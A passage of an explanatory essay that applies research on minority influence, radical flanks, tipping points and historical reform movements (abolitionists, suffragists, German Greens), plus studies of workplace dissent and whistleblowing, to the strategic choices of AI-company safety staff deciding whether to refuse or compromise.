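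Gabriel Mugny tested the distinction in politics by having participants read texts from minority groups, such as ecologists and opponents of the military, whose positions were equally far from ordinary opinion. In the rigid version, a group declared itself "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme. In the flexible version, it was "rather" in favour on some of them. Readers judged both groups equally consistent, but the flexible one generally won more open agreement. The two usually did equally well on indirect measures. In a few studies, readers moved away from a minority that seemed dogmatic. Rigid groups also did worse in some studies when readers could attribute their stubbornness to the members' psychology, which suggests that executives could reduce a refuser's influence by describing her as anxious or fanatical.

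Mugny thought researchers had wrongly treated two audiences as one. A minority confronts both the people who set the rules, whom he called power, and the wider population that lives by them. In his view, it must refuse to compromise with power, or the population won't see it as an alternative, but it must negotiate with the population. In an AI company, leadership would be the power and other staff the population. A refuser following Mugny would tell executives that she won't accept training without adequate safeguards, and ask colleagues which tests they would consider adequate.

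It is hard for a refuser to be firm with executives and flexible with colleagues when both work in the same building. Schelling's tactic depends on leadership believing that she cannot settle for less, and executives who hear that she has been flexible with colleagues may take it as a hint of what she would accept. She can reduce this risk by being flexible only about matters outside the standard, such as the method of testing or the wording of a memo.

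Nemeth also studied minorities that compromised on substance. In a study that tutor2u summarises, groups of four had to agree on compensation for the victim of a ski-lift accident, and one member was an actor who argued for a low sum. He had little or no effect on the others when he refused to move, and more when he raised his offer slightly. The result favours incrementalists, but so does the task, because a sum of money can change in small steps and there is always a compromise between the two sides. A refuser would say that a promise to stop training has no such midpoint, because a company that may break the promise whenever keeping it becomes too burdensome has not committed to anything.

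### Standards without a price

A bigger offer can make agreement less likely when a deal involves what psychologists call a sacred value, which its holder refuses to trade for money or other material goods at any rate. The bargaining game in the previous section assumes this never happens. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki tested such values in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007) by asking Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students to react to imaginary peace deals. Each deal required the respondents' own side to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right of return. One version asked only for that sacrifice, another added a material benefit, and a third had the other side make a symbolic sacrifice over something it held sacred. Among people who held the issue sacred,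 the material benefit increased support for violent opposition to the deal, and the other side's sacrifice reduced it.

Nobody in these studies had to accept or reject a real treaty, and a war over land differs greatly from an argument about model testing. Still, the finding suggests that if executives offered a refuser a larger research budget for dropping her demand for a pause, she might take it as a bribe and become harder to satisfy. She might respond better if they gave up something they cared about, such as their claim to have been right to race.

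A standard can be non-negotiable without being sacred. One researcher may reject published risk reports because she has calculated that they will make a dangerous company look responsible, but she would change her mind if new evidence showed that reports slow companies down. Another may turn down the same offer because she thinks helping to train an unsafe model is wrong whatever the consequences, so that evidence would not change her mind. Leadership may struggle to tell them apart, since anyone who bargains over an ordinary interest gains by claiming that her conscience forbids compromise.

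### Resentment of people who refuse

Refusers can also irritate people who share their concerns. In *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2012), Julia Minson and Benoît Monin studied how meat eaters react to vegetarians. When participants wrote down words they associated with vegetarians, 47% included negative ones. The more they expected vegetarians to feel morally superior, the more negative their words were. In a second study, participants who were first asked how they thought vegetarians would judge meat eaters rated vegetarians less favourably than those who gave their ratings first. Participants were reacting to criticism they imagined, since no vegetarian had criticised them.

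Monin, Pamela Sawyer and Matthew Marquez had already found in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (2008) that the resentment depends on what the observer has done. Participants who had gone along with a task that had racist overtones disliked someone who refused to do it, while people who had only watched preferred the refuser.

An incrementalist who has just approved a weak safety policy is in the position of those who went along. She may hear a colleague's refusal as an accusation, even if he has said that he is describing only his own conscience, as Leo Gao did with his limits on capabilities work. A journalist or legislator is more like those who watched. Refusal may therefore win more admiration outside the company than inside it, and refusers who judge their support by the public response could overestimate how many colleagues would join them.

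### How many people it takes to change a convention

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, measured how large a committed minority has to be before everyone else follows it. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired members at random, showed both the same photograph of a face, and asked each to type a name for it. Both gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's answer and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on a single name.

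Then actors posing as ordinary players began to insist on a different name. In five groups, the actors made up less than 25% of the members, and by the end an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name. In the other five, they made up 25% to 31%, and a majority of the other players switched every time. In two groups of the same size, one extra actor made the difference between failure and success. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the tipping point in this experiment was somewhere between those figures.

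Centola and colleagues explain the jump with a simple model. Each player remembers roughly the last 12 names that partners used and types the most common one. By chance, some players meet several committed people in quick succession and switch to the new name, which they then spread. If the minority is too small, these converts meet enough users of the old name to switch back. In simulations with large populations, the threshold was 24.2%, but it depended heavily on memory. It fell to little more than 10% when players remembered four names and rose to 40% when they remembered 100. When players valued a match on the new name twice as highly as one on the old name, a minority of less than 10% was enough.

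Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure, and other work bears them out:

- *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports estimates from 3.5% to 40%.
- In the simulations of *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, nothing changed when the committed made up less than 19%. Between 19% and 25%, the result depended on how many of the others were inclined to explore.
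- *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives 20–30% as the typical range and says that thresholds vary with the structure of the group and the way people think.
- Groups of AI language models can tip too. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), a name that the models already favoured took a larger minority to dislodge.

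The players had no reason to prefer one name over another, and nobody was in charge. A new name becomes the convention once most people adopt it, but an AI company's executives can keep training a model even if most employees come to favour a pause. It therefore does not follow that a quarter of the staff could force the company to stop. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* similarly distinguishes social norms, which shift with people's sense of what is appropriate, from formal institutions or rules from above.

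The experiment is more relevant to customs that no executive sets, such as whether colleagues expect one another to raise safety worries before a launch, or whether turning down capabilities work looks principled or lazy. Six committed people would make up a quarter of a team of 24, and Nate Soares's 12 respected employees would make up a quarter of a group of 48, though respected people may have more influence than the anonymous players did. But any committed minority can use the same mechanism. New recruits who care only about speed could overturn a cautious custom, and a company that hires quickly has many employees who remember little of how things used to be done.

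The actors also lost nothing by persisting, since they were working for the experimenters. Suppose a real player in a group of 24 had insisted on the new name along with five others. Before anyone else switched, she would have met a fellow insister in 5 out of 23 rounds on average and lost nearly 6 cents a round, ignoring the floor at zero. Refusers at a company have to bear equivalent losses until their colleagues start to join them, and some will give up before then.

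### Radical tactics and radical demands

Public opinion experiments have tested the radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, showed American online participants descriptions of two activist groups. The first group's demands and tactics were each either moderate or radical, and the second group was always the same moderate one. An experiment on animal rights had 1,116 participants, and one on climate change had 1,656.

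The radical tactics were more extreme than anything an office worker is likely to try. Animal rights activists blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence. Climate activists damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars. The radical demands were an end to all human use of animal products and an end to all fossil fuels within a year. Average support for the moderate group was as follows.

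| The other group's demands and tactics | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Moderate demands, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical demands, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical demands, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15 in the second. Both gains were small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical demands had no reliable effect on support in either experiment.

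Radical demands reduced support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, they cut it from 4.46 to 2.53, while radical tactics cut it from 3.94 to 2.99. A safety faction that asks for a halt to all training, but only through memos and resignations, belongs in the third row of the table. These results suggest it would lose a lot of sympathy and do little for the incrementalists. Office workers might see a walkout as a radical tactic, but Simpson and colleagues didn't test anything so mild.

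They acknowledge that their design also favoured a positive result. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes the contrast between them more noticeable. Over a longer period, people might stop distinguishing between the groups and hold the radicals' conduct against the moderates.

A survey of responses to a real campaign found a similar effect. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund supports climate campaigners and so has an interest in the result, but Ostarek's team published the study in *Nature Sustainability*. They linked the increase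 to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. But the survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests, and a United Nations climate summit was under way at the time, so other news coverage may have contributed.

Later experiments have had conflicting results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found that protests such as blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and did not increase support for a more moderate group. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme tactics turned people against the activists who used them, but the researchers found no evidence of harm to the wider movement. Kane (2025),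 in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, also calls the evidence mixed, although the 2024 paper he tried to replicate had reported that radicals can help moderates in Britain and the United States.

Part of the disagreement may come from how moderates behave. *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with 1,407 non-activist Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained public support by distancing themselves from radicals. An incrementalist could likewise try to gain executives' support by distancing herself from refusers, but this would also weaken the refusers' pressure on the executives.

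### An employer as the audience

Simpson and colleagues chose to measure public support rather than direct pressure on institutions. An AI company's leadership is a much smaller audience that already knows the people involved. A chief executive may have worked with both the moderate and the refuser for years, and may know that they share an office and read each other's drafts. He would find it harder to see them as separate groups than a stranger reading two short descriptions would. He may also gain by treating them as one group. Simpson and colleagues expect that opponents who manage to link moderates to radicals can shrink or even reverse the benefit to the moderates.

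Most laboratory participants who agreed with a minority faced nothing worse than brief embarrassment, but an employee who agrees with a refuser may lose a promotion or access to a project. Butera and colleagues cite a 1979 study in which consistent dissenters had less influence in close-knit groups, especially where the group could easily reject them. Many safety teams are close-knit, and leadership can remove a member. Fear of removal would widen the gap between what colleagues believe and what they will sign, so an anonymous poll would measure a refuser's influence better than a petition.

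Safety staff have one advantage over the actors in these experiments, which is their expertise. Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996) noted in *Self definition defensive processing and influence* that researchers often define a minority as people with no special competence or status. A specialist in dangerous capabilities has special competence, and executives may have hired her to tell them things they don't know, so she could be far more persuasive than an actor who calls a blue slide green.

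A staff member who refuses to compromise loses her advantage if leadership can explain her view away. In a 1984 experiment, Mugny had participants judge the lengths of lines alongside a dissenting minority, which changed their indirect judgements but not the answers they gave openly. He then told other participants that the task involved optical illusions, and used a ruler to show them that lines which looked different were the same length. The minority now influenced neither kind of judgement, because people assumed its members had fallen for the illusion. Colleagues who come to believe that safety researchers always predict disaster might dismiss a correct warning just as quickly, and nobody in the company can settle the matter by measurement before the model is trained.

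## Reform movements that split over compromise

Political movements have argued over compromise for much longer than staff at AI labs have, often with prison, money and old friendships at stake, and some have split permanently. Historians can usually establish what the refusers and the moderates each obtained, but it is much harder to show that refusal or compromise was the reason.

### What 53 protest groups obtained

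In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson compared 53 organisations drawn at random from the hundreds that had challenged some authority in the United States between 1800 and 1945. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, describes Gamson's two measures of success. An organisation won acceptance if its opponent came to treat it as a legitimate spokesman for its cause. It won new advantages if the people it spoke for gained something during the campaign or its aftermath.

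A protest group can win recognition without winning the changes it wants, and vice versa. If executives gave a safety researcher a seat on a review committee but changed nothing she objected to, Gamson would call the result co-optation. If they adopted the test she had asked for but refused to deal with her group, he would call it pre-emption.

According to *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, 58% of the groups won acceptance, new advantages or both. Abigail Fuller counts 49% that won most or all of the advantages they sought. Formal schisms split 43% of the groups, and those groups were less likely to succeed. Groups with several demands did worse than groups with one, and groups that tried to displace their opponents, for example by getting a boss fired, did worse than those that wanted only a policy change.

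These findings suggest that splitting and making many demands hurt a movement's chances, but they provide little evidence that refusing to bargain does. Staff who insist that a company stop training until its safeguards pass a test are making one demand, and it leaves the executives in their jobs. Gamson's evidence suggests that a faction that also wanted a new chief executive and a different business model would be less likely to succeed, however willing it was to negotiate.

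Some of the groups may also have split because they were already losing, since members of a failing group have more to quarrel about. Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019), in *Infighting and Insurrection*, add that Gamson measured conflict only by formal schism. He therefore couldn't tell whether disagreement harms a group whose members stay together.

Gamson had published his complete data, and in 1980 Jack Goldstone used them to challenge his conclusions. Goldstone found that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on whether or when it succeeded, and that success came during national crises. If he was right, whether staff refuse or accept incremental commitments matters less than when they make their demands. Gamson replied in the same journal. Giugni describes the exchange as mostly a dispute about method, and Goldstone's objections included Gamson's choice of groups and his indicators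 of success.

In 1992 Frey and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by running the analysis on Gamson's original data, a version with Goldstone's changes, and a version with their own. Groups that avoided factionalism and didn't try to displace their opponents were still more likely to win new advantages. But Frey's team accepted part of Goldstone's case and called for a model that includes both strategy and circumstances. With only 53 groups, a large share of them trade unions, no statistical method can cleanly separate the effects of the two.

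A later study by Cress and Snow of fifteen organisations that campaigned for homeless people found that the successful ones either used disruptive tactics and had allies on the city council, or avoided disruption in cities that had already shown they would respond to homelessness. When a group had council allies in such a city, its tactics made no difference.

### Who paid the moderates

The best-known historical evidence for a radical flank effect comes from funding data. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, Haines argued that the growth of Black radicalism benefited moderate civil rights organisations. He ranked seven organisations from the most moderate, the National Urban League, to the most radical, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), and traced how much money each received between 1952 and 1970 from outside donors such as foundations, churches,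 companies and the government.

Outside income generally rose from 1957 for the moderate civil rights organisations and generally fell after 1965 for the two most radical ones, SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* reports that contributions to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) increased tenfold over several years in the 1960s, after newer groups had taken up sit-ins and other direct action. In the 1950s, white authorities in the Deep South had considered the NAACP itself too radical to tolerate.

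Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, points out that 46% of Haines's income figures are estimates or missing. Haines also credited the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers with making moderates more acceptable, but left both out of the income analysis. Funding for the movement as a whole grew dramatically in the 1960s, so a moderate organisation might have received more even without radicals. The better evidence for Haines is that donors gave less to the radicals while they gave more to the moderates, which suggests that donors were choosing between the two and that the moderates gained at the radicals' expense.

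Moderates sometimes exaggerate their differences with radicals to win over opponents. Kretschmer's *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* describes a campaign to write women's equality into the Texas constitution. Self-described moderates overstated their division from the movement's "radicals" and presented themselves as the radicals' enemies, which persuaded conservative lawmakers to work with them. Legislators who had strongly opposed the moderates' narrow bill began to support it. The researchers who studied the campaign thought activists should try this only when officials are hostile and other routes have closed, because united movements do better where officials will listen. Incrementalists who did this inside an AI company would have to keep working alongside the colleagues they had described as dangerous.

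### How a quarrel becomes a schism

Most quarrels in movements don't end in a split. Ghaziani and Kretschmer distinguish infighting, in which people who share a cause argue about its direction, from a schism, in which some of them formally break away. Between the two, members may form organised factions. Infighting can help a group decide what it stands for, and a schism happens when the group fails to resolve its disputes.

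Splits often follow a decision that allows only yes or no. In its early years, the American feminist organisation NOW decided to support abortion rights, and a group of conservative members from Ohio walked out of the conference and later founded the Women's Equity Action League. NOW's decision to support the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed women legal equality, drove out members with ties to trade unions, because the amendment would have invalidated labour protections the unions had won for women. Both groups could have stayed through years of disagreement, but not once NOW had officially taken the other side.

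Deborah Balser looked for causes outside the organisation. She compared SNCC with Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), the American Federation of Labor and the environmental group Earth First!, and found that four kinds of outside pressure contributed to factionalism and schism:

- changes in political opportunities, such as gaining or losing allies in government
- control by the authorities, including infiltration and repression
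- the supply of money, meeting places and media attention
- relations with other organisations in the same movement

When SDS's opposition to the Vietnam War seemed to be getting nowhere, one wing became readier to use violence, while another argued that throwing rocks at police would alienate the public. The two wings had disagreed before, but they had to choose once other routes were closed. Balser also found that a loosely run movement tolerates dissent well in stable times, when each faction can go its own way. Under threat, members press one another to unite, and a disagreement they used to ignore becomes intolerable. An AI company might go through something similar when a rival's release or a government's demand forces it to choose between its safety promise and its position.

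Success can split a group too. Kretschmer notes that schisms are common when a movement is popular and well funded, because people who leave can easily support a new organisation and have less reason to settle their differences. AI researchers were in the same position during an investment boom, including the OpenAI staff who left to found Anthropic. Victory has a similar effect, because people who have won the one thing they all wanted discover that they disagree about what to pursue next.

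### The abolitionists in 1840

The American Anti-Slavery Society, founded in 1833 to demand the immediate end of slavery, split at its annual meeting in May 1840. William Lloyd Garrison, its best-known member, refused to limit women's role in the society as a way to keep the churches' support. He also refused to endorse party politics, because he thought American government rested on force and was bound to slavery. His opponents, led by the merchant Lewis Tappan, thought women's rights would drive away supporters, and many of them considered voting against slavery a duty. When the meeting voted 557 to 451 to put a woman, Abby Kelley, on its business committee, Tappan and his allies walked out and formed a rival society.

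The moderates left, and Garrison, who had the votes, kept the society's name. The historian Aileen Kraditor argued in 1969 that he wanted the society open to anyone who favoured immediate abolition, whatever their views on women or elections, and that his opponents were the ones trying to narrow it.

Other opponents of Garrison had founded the Liberty Party shortly before the split. They too had a non-negotiable standard, which was never to vote for a candidate who tolerated slavery. The party won about 7,000 votes for president in 1840 and 62,000 in 1844. Almost 16,000 of the 1844 votes came from New York. Henry Clay lost that state to James Polk by about 5,000 votes, and with it the presidency. Clay owned slaves but had been wary of annexing Texas, while Polk campaigned for annexation and soon took the country into a war with Mexico for more land. If a third of the Liberty voters in New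 York had accepted Clay as the lesser evil, he would have won the election.

In 1848 most of the Liberty Party compromised by joining the new Free Soil Party, which asked only that slavery stay out of the western territories and won about 10% of the national vote. The Republicans took up the same demand and won the presidency with it in 1860. The political abolitionists thus gained power as they asked for less. Garrison's wing never gained power, but it kept immediate abolition in public view and gave women such as Kelley a place to lead.

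Neither strategy ended slavery by itself, and the Civil War is the strongest rival explanation for its end. In March 1861 Congress sent the states a constitutional amendment that would have permanently protected slavery where it already existed, and Abraham Lincoln said he had no objection. Four years of war made abolition possible, as did the enslaved people who escaped to the Union army in large numbers. W. E. B. Du Bois later called their flight a general strike and estimated that half a million took part. Abolitionists can claim some credit for the war's outcome, since the southern states seceded after a party with roots in antislavery politics won an election, but neither those who walked out of the 1840 meeting nor those who stayed were planning for that.

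### Votes for American women

After the Civil War, reformers who wanted votes for both Black Americans and women had to decide whether to support a partial gain. The Fifteenth Amendment would forbid states to deny anyone the vote because of race, but would still let them deny it because of sex. Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony refused to support it unless it included women, and Stanton attacked it in openly racist terms. Lucy Stone and her allies accepted it as progress, as did Frederick Douglass, who argued that Black men in the South needed the vote to protect their lives.

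In May 1869 Stanton and Anthony founded the National Woman Suffrage Association, which sought a federal amendment giving women the vote. Stone's side formed the American Woman Suffrage Association in November and worked mainly through the states. The Fifteenth Amendment took effect in 1870 without Stanton and Anthony's support, so their refusal to back it had lost them allies and gained women nothing. But the moderates gained little for women either. The Senate rejected a women's suffrage amendment in 1887 by 34 votes to 16, and most state campaigns failed.

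The two associations merged in 1890. Colorado adopted women's suffrage in 1893 and Utah and Idaho in 1896, but no other state did so until 1910. This slow progress suggests that division had not been the main obstacle. Unity also required compromises. In 1903, to keep its white southern members, the merged association let its state branches decide whether to admit Black women, who were harmed by a concession they had not made.

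The next split was over tactics. Alice Paul and Lucy Burns broke with the association in 1914 and later led the National Woman's Party. They opposed even Democrats who supported women's suffrage, because they held the whole governing party responsible for blocking it. They began picketing the White House in January 1917 and refused to suspend their campaign when the United States entered the First World War. The authorities jailed many of the picketers and force-fed those who went on hunger strike. Carrie Chapman Catt, who led the larger association, condemned the picketing, supported the war effort and kept her access to President Woodrow Wilson.

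Wilson endorsed the amendment in January 1918. The next day the House of Representatives approved it by 274 votes to 136, the minimum needed for a two-thirds majority. The dates fit three explanations equally well. Paul's admirers can point out that the arrests had embarrassed a president who claimed to be fighting for democracy, while Catt's can point to New York, the most populous state, where men had voted for women's suffrage two months earlier after a long campaign by moderates. The pickets may also have made Catt seem easier to deal with by comparison.

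Elections are another possible explanation. The political scientist Dawn Teele argued in *Forging the Franchise* (2018) that politicians extend the vote when they face close competition and expect to gain from new voters, though she also gives weight to how well women organised. By 1918 many members of Congress already depended on women's votes in their home states. The Senate still rejected the amendment that October and again in February 1919, and passed it in June only after an election had changed its membership. The National Woman's Party also had limited influence over elections. In 1916 it urged women to vote against Wilson, but he won ten of the twelve states where women could vote for president.

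After ratification in 1920, Catt's association became the League of Women Voters. Paul's party turned to the Equal Rights Amendment, which reached Congress in 1923. The League and many labour reformers opposed the amendment because it threatened protective laws for working women. Union members gave the same reason when they left NOW more than forty years later.

### The German Greens

The West German Greens entered the national parliament in 1983 and soon divided over whether to govern. The "Fundis", or fundamentalists, refused to govern with the Social Democrats unless that party accepted demands such as an immediate end to nuclear power. The "Realos", or realists, accepted slower change in return for ministries. In December 1985 the Realo Joschka Fischer became environment minister in the state of Hesse, and the Fundis saw this as joining the system they had meant to oppose.

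The Realos also had limits on what they would accept. Fischer's coalition collapsed in February 1987 when he insisted on stopping a plutonium plant that the Social Democrats wanted to license. His party had accepted a government that kept nuclear reactors running for 14 months, but it gave up its ministry over this one plant. An incrementalist can still refuse a compromise, and can do so after gaining something that leadership doesn't want to lose.

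In December 1988, delegates at a party congress removed the Fundi-led national executive after a scandal over money. Two years later the western Greens won only 4.8% of the vote in the west and lost all their seats in the national parliament. The party reformed its organisation in 1991, and Jutta Ditfurth, the most prominent Fundi, left to found a small party that never entered parliament. In 1998 the Greens joined a national government with Fischer as foreign minister. They had to support NATO's air war over Kosovo, although many of them had come from the peace movement, and delegates at a stormy congress in 1999 backed the leadership's position by 444 votes to 318. In 2002 the Greens obtained a law to phase out nuclear power over about two decades.

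Party competition explains much of this apparent victory for compromise. The Greens' 1990 defeat came in the first election after German reunification, when they campaigned on climate change while most voters were thinking about the new country. A special rule gave seats to any party that won 5% in either the east or the west. The Greens' eastern allies passed that mark, so a single list would have brought in western members too, but the eastern Greens did not join the western party until the day after the vote. In 1998 the Greens entered government even though their share of the vote fell from 7.3% to 6.7%, because the Social Democrats had gained enough votes to end 16 years of conservative rule.

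Outside events also determined how the nuclear policy turned out. A later government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself the next year after the Fukushima disaster. The last reactors closed in 2023. The Fundis never came close to getting an immediate shutdown, though they could say that one would have avoided decades of risk.

### Why hindsight misleads

Successful movements leave archives, biographies and public holidays, while a failed one may leave only a few pamphlets. The movements available for study therefore differ systematically from all those that existed, a problem known as selection bias.

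Suppose 100 movements refuse a partial offer and 100 accept one. Ten of the refusers win everything they wanted and 90 disappear, while 70 of those that accepted gain something small. A century later, readers find ten inspiring books about movements that wouldn't compromise and hardly anything about the 90 that failed. The 70 modest reforms have become so ordinary that nobody remembers who fought for them. This record makes refusal appear to work, even though a movement deciding whether to refuse would have faced a 90% chance of getting nothing. Gamson's random sample reduced this problem but couldn't remove it, because he could only draw groups that had left some trace.

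The bias can also make conflict look more destructive than it is. Kretschmer points out that outsiders mostly see the disputes a group failed to manage. Few people notice when a thriving organisation produces a breakaway group and both survive. When a movement declines, observers look for someone to blame and find factions that may have existed for years. This happened with the British anti-nuclear movement, whose members had disagreed about policy and strategy from the start.

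People who take part in a split also write its history. Stanton and Anthony helped compile the first volumes of the *History of Woman Suffrage*, and Stone declined to cooperate. Her association received only one chapter, compiled by Stanton's daughter. The historian Lisa Tetrault has shown how much Stanton and Anthony's version shaped later memory of the movement, including the belief that it began in 1848 at Seneca Falls, at a meeting Stanton had helped organise.

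Even historians' judgement of Garrison changed with the times, though the facts about the 1840 meeting hardly did. In 1933 Gilbert Barnes treated him as a liability to the abolitionists. Kraditor defended his strategy in the 1960s, when the civil rights movement had made agitation look more reasonable.

### What a company lacks

Members of these movements had powers that AI company employees lack. Garrison won in 1840 because anyone who paid dues and came to the meeting could vote, and both sides had brought supporters. Green delegates could remove an executive committee. Suffragists could campaign against a senator and see him lose his seat. At an AI company, staff don't elect the chief executive, outsiders can't join a faction by paying dues, and no public vote decides whether to train a model.

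Freeman (1979), in *Model for Analyzing the Strategic Options of Social Movement Organizations*, observes that most movements are not under hierarchical control. Companies are, so the people a safety faction wants to influence can dismiss its members. Tappan and Garrison competed for control of an antislavery society, but their main opponents were slaveholders outside it, so both could keep attacking slavery after the split. An employee who breaks with her company loses access to its models, its test results and the meetings where colleagues might have listened to her.

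Employees have some advantages over activists. A researcher may see the chief executive every week, while the groups Gamson studied had to get their opponents' attention. A few specialists can also interrupt a company's work more directly than a picket can interrupt a government's. And leadership can grant a request the same day, without needing a two-thirds vote in a legislature.

A split also has different consequences in the AI industry. When suffragists split, the country gained a second suffrage organisation, and having two did not in itself make it harder for women to win the vote. Safety staff who leave to found another AI company need computing power and investors, and they may have to build competitive models to get either. Leaving frees them from the old leadership, but it can add another competitor to the race that worried them.

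## Studies of dissent inside companies

Most employees who disagree with their company complain to a manager or colleague rather than join a movement. A few report misconduct or organise. Management researchers have studied this behaviour since the 1980s with questionnaires, interviews and company records. Like AI company staff, and unlike Garrison's followers, the employees they studied worked under executives who could dismiss them. But the disputes were mostly about fraud and fair treatment, and rarely about whether the company should make its product at all.

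### Who hears the objection

Kassing (1998), in *Development and Validation of the Organizational Dissent Scale*, built a questionnaire that sorts dissent by its audience. Articulated dissent reaches someone who can act on it, such as a manager. Latent dissent goes to colleagues, often because the speaker thinks managers would be hostile or wouldn't listen. Displaced dissent goes only to family and friends outside the organisation.

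The memo to executives that Neel Nanda prefers would count as articulated dissent, and complaining about those executives to other safety researchers as latent dissent. A letter to a newspaper or a regulator fits none of the categories, so a survey of an AI company's staff using this questionnaire could miss the form of refusal with the most serious consequences.

Later surveys with the scale found that employees on good terms with their supervisors reported more articulated dissent, while those on poor terms complained more to colleagues. A survey of 239 managers in New Zealand found that those who voiced disagreement to either group were more likely to perceive bullying at work. Because these surveys collected all their data at once, they can't separate cause from effect. A good supervisor may encourage people to speak, or tactful critics may get on better with their supervisors. Similarly,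 bullied employees may have more to complain about.

The scale measures how people speak but not what they want. A refuser and an incrementalist who write the same number of memos would get similar scores, even if the refuser would resign over a weak answer and the incrementalist would accept it. Questionnaires also tend to reach people who still work at the company. The National Communication Association's *It gave everybody a voice* describes a study that deliberately looked at employees who stayed through the Great Resignation, the wave of departures during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those who left might have described the same workplaces differently.

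### Intending to report and reporting

Whistleblowers report wrongdoing to someone who may be able to stop it, inside or outside the organisation. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would report than to whether they actually did. These correlations don't measure what share of the people who say they would report go on to do so.

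A likely reason is that questions about imaginary fraud come with clear facts and no consequences. The respondent also describes her own values on the same form, so her answers tend to be consistent. A real employee may have ambiguous evidence and need her salary to pay a mortgage. Yet Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, complained that researchers kept warning about the gap between intention and behaviour without testing it, and had made little progress since 2005. If half of a company's safety staff said in a survey that they would join a walkout, nobody could confidently predict from that how many would stop work.

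Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran thought context was probably the best predictor of retaliation. Janet Near and Marcia Miceli's *Retaliation Against Whistle Blowers* (1986), an older study of American federal employees, suggests what that context includes. Whistleblowers were more likely to suffer reprisals if their managers didn't support them or if they had taken the matter outside the organization.

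A refuser who talks to the press may therefore run a greater risk than an incrementalist who writes memos. But people often go outside the company because managers have already rebuffed them, so the comparison mixes the effect of going outside with the effect of hostile managers. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission showing that three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received its awards had first tried to resolve the matter internally. The figure leaves out people whose companies fixed the problem, since they had little reason to contact the regulator.

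Some later studies test whether companies behave better after someone reports a problem. Jaron Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing* (2017) found that companies which had faced whistleblowing allegations later had fewer accounting irregularities and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) found that companies whose staff made more use of internal hotlines had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. Hotlines may reveal problems early, but listening to staff might by itself lead to both more hotline reports and fewer lawsuits.

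Both studies concern conduct that courts and regulators can punish. An accountant who reports fraud can tell executives which law they are breaking, but a safety researcher who objects to a training run is usually objecting to something legal. Her position is closer to the accountant's if she can show that the company has broken its own published safety policy, though the company can often rewrite that policy.

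### Tempered radicals

*Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995), by Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully, describes people much like the incrementalists. Tempered radicals, such as feminists teaching in business schools, are committed to their organisation and also to a cause at odds with its culture. They want to succeed in an institution they also want to change, so their colleagues may find them too radical while activists outside call them sell-outs.

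Meyerson and Scully favoured "small wins", limited changes that people can achieve soon and build on. At an AI company, a small win might be a rule that a safety researcher attends every launch meeting. The rule would get managers used to hearing objections and show the researcher who resists them, but she might never get any further concessions.

Meyerson and Scully took the danger of absorption seriously. Someone who hides her aims until she is senior enough to act on them may be changed by the years of hiding. An advocate who always defends her cause as good for profits may start to judge it by profits. Meyerson and Scully thought ties to people outside the company who shared the cause could protect her. Leo Gao added a similar safeguard to his pledge.

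Much of the research on tempered radicals relies on interviews. These can reveal what company records don't contain, such as a demand an employee decided not to make, or her reason for staying after she lost an argument. They are much worse at showing whether her employer co-opted her. Suppose an AI researcher wanted a pause in 2023 but was content with risk reports by 2026. She says she learned what was achievable. Bagiński and Buteau would suspect that the job had changed her. She may not know which explanation is right, because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

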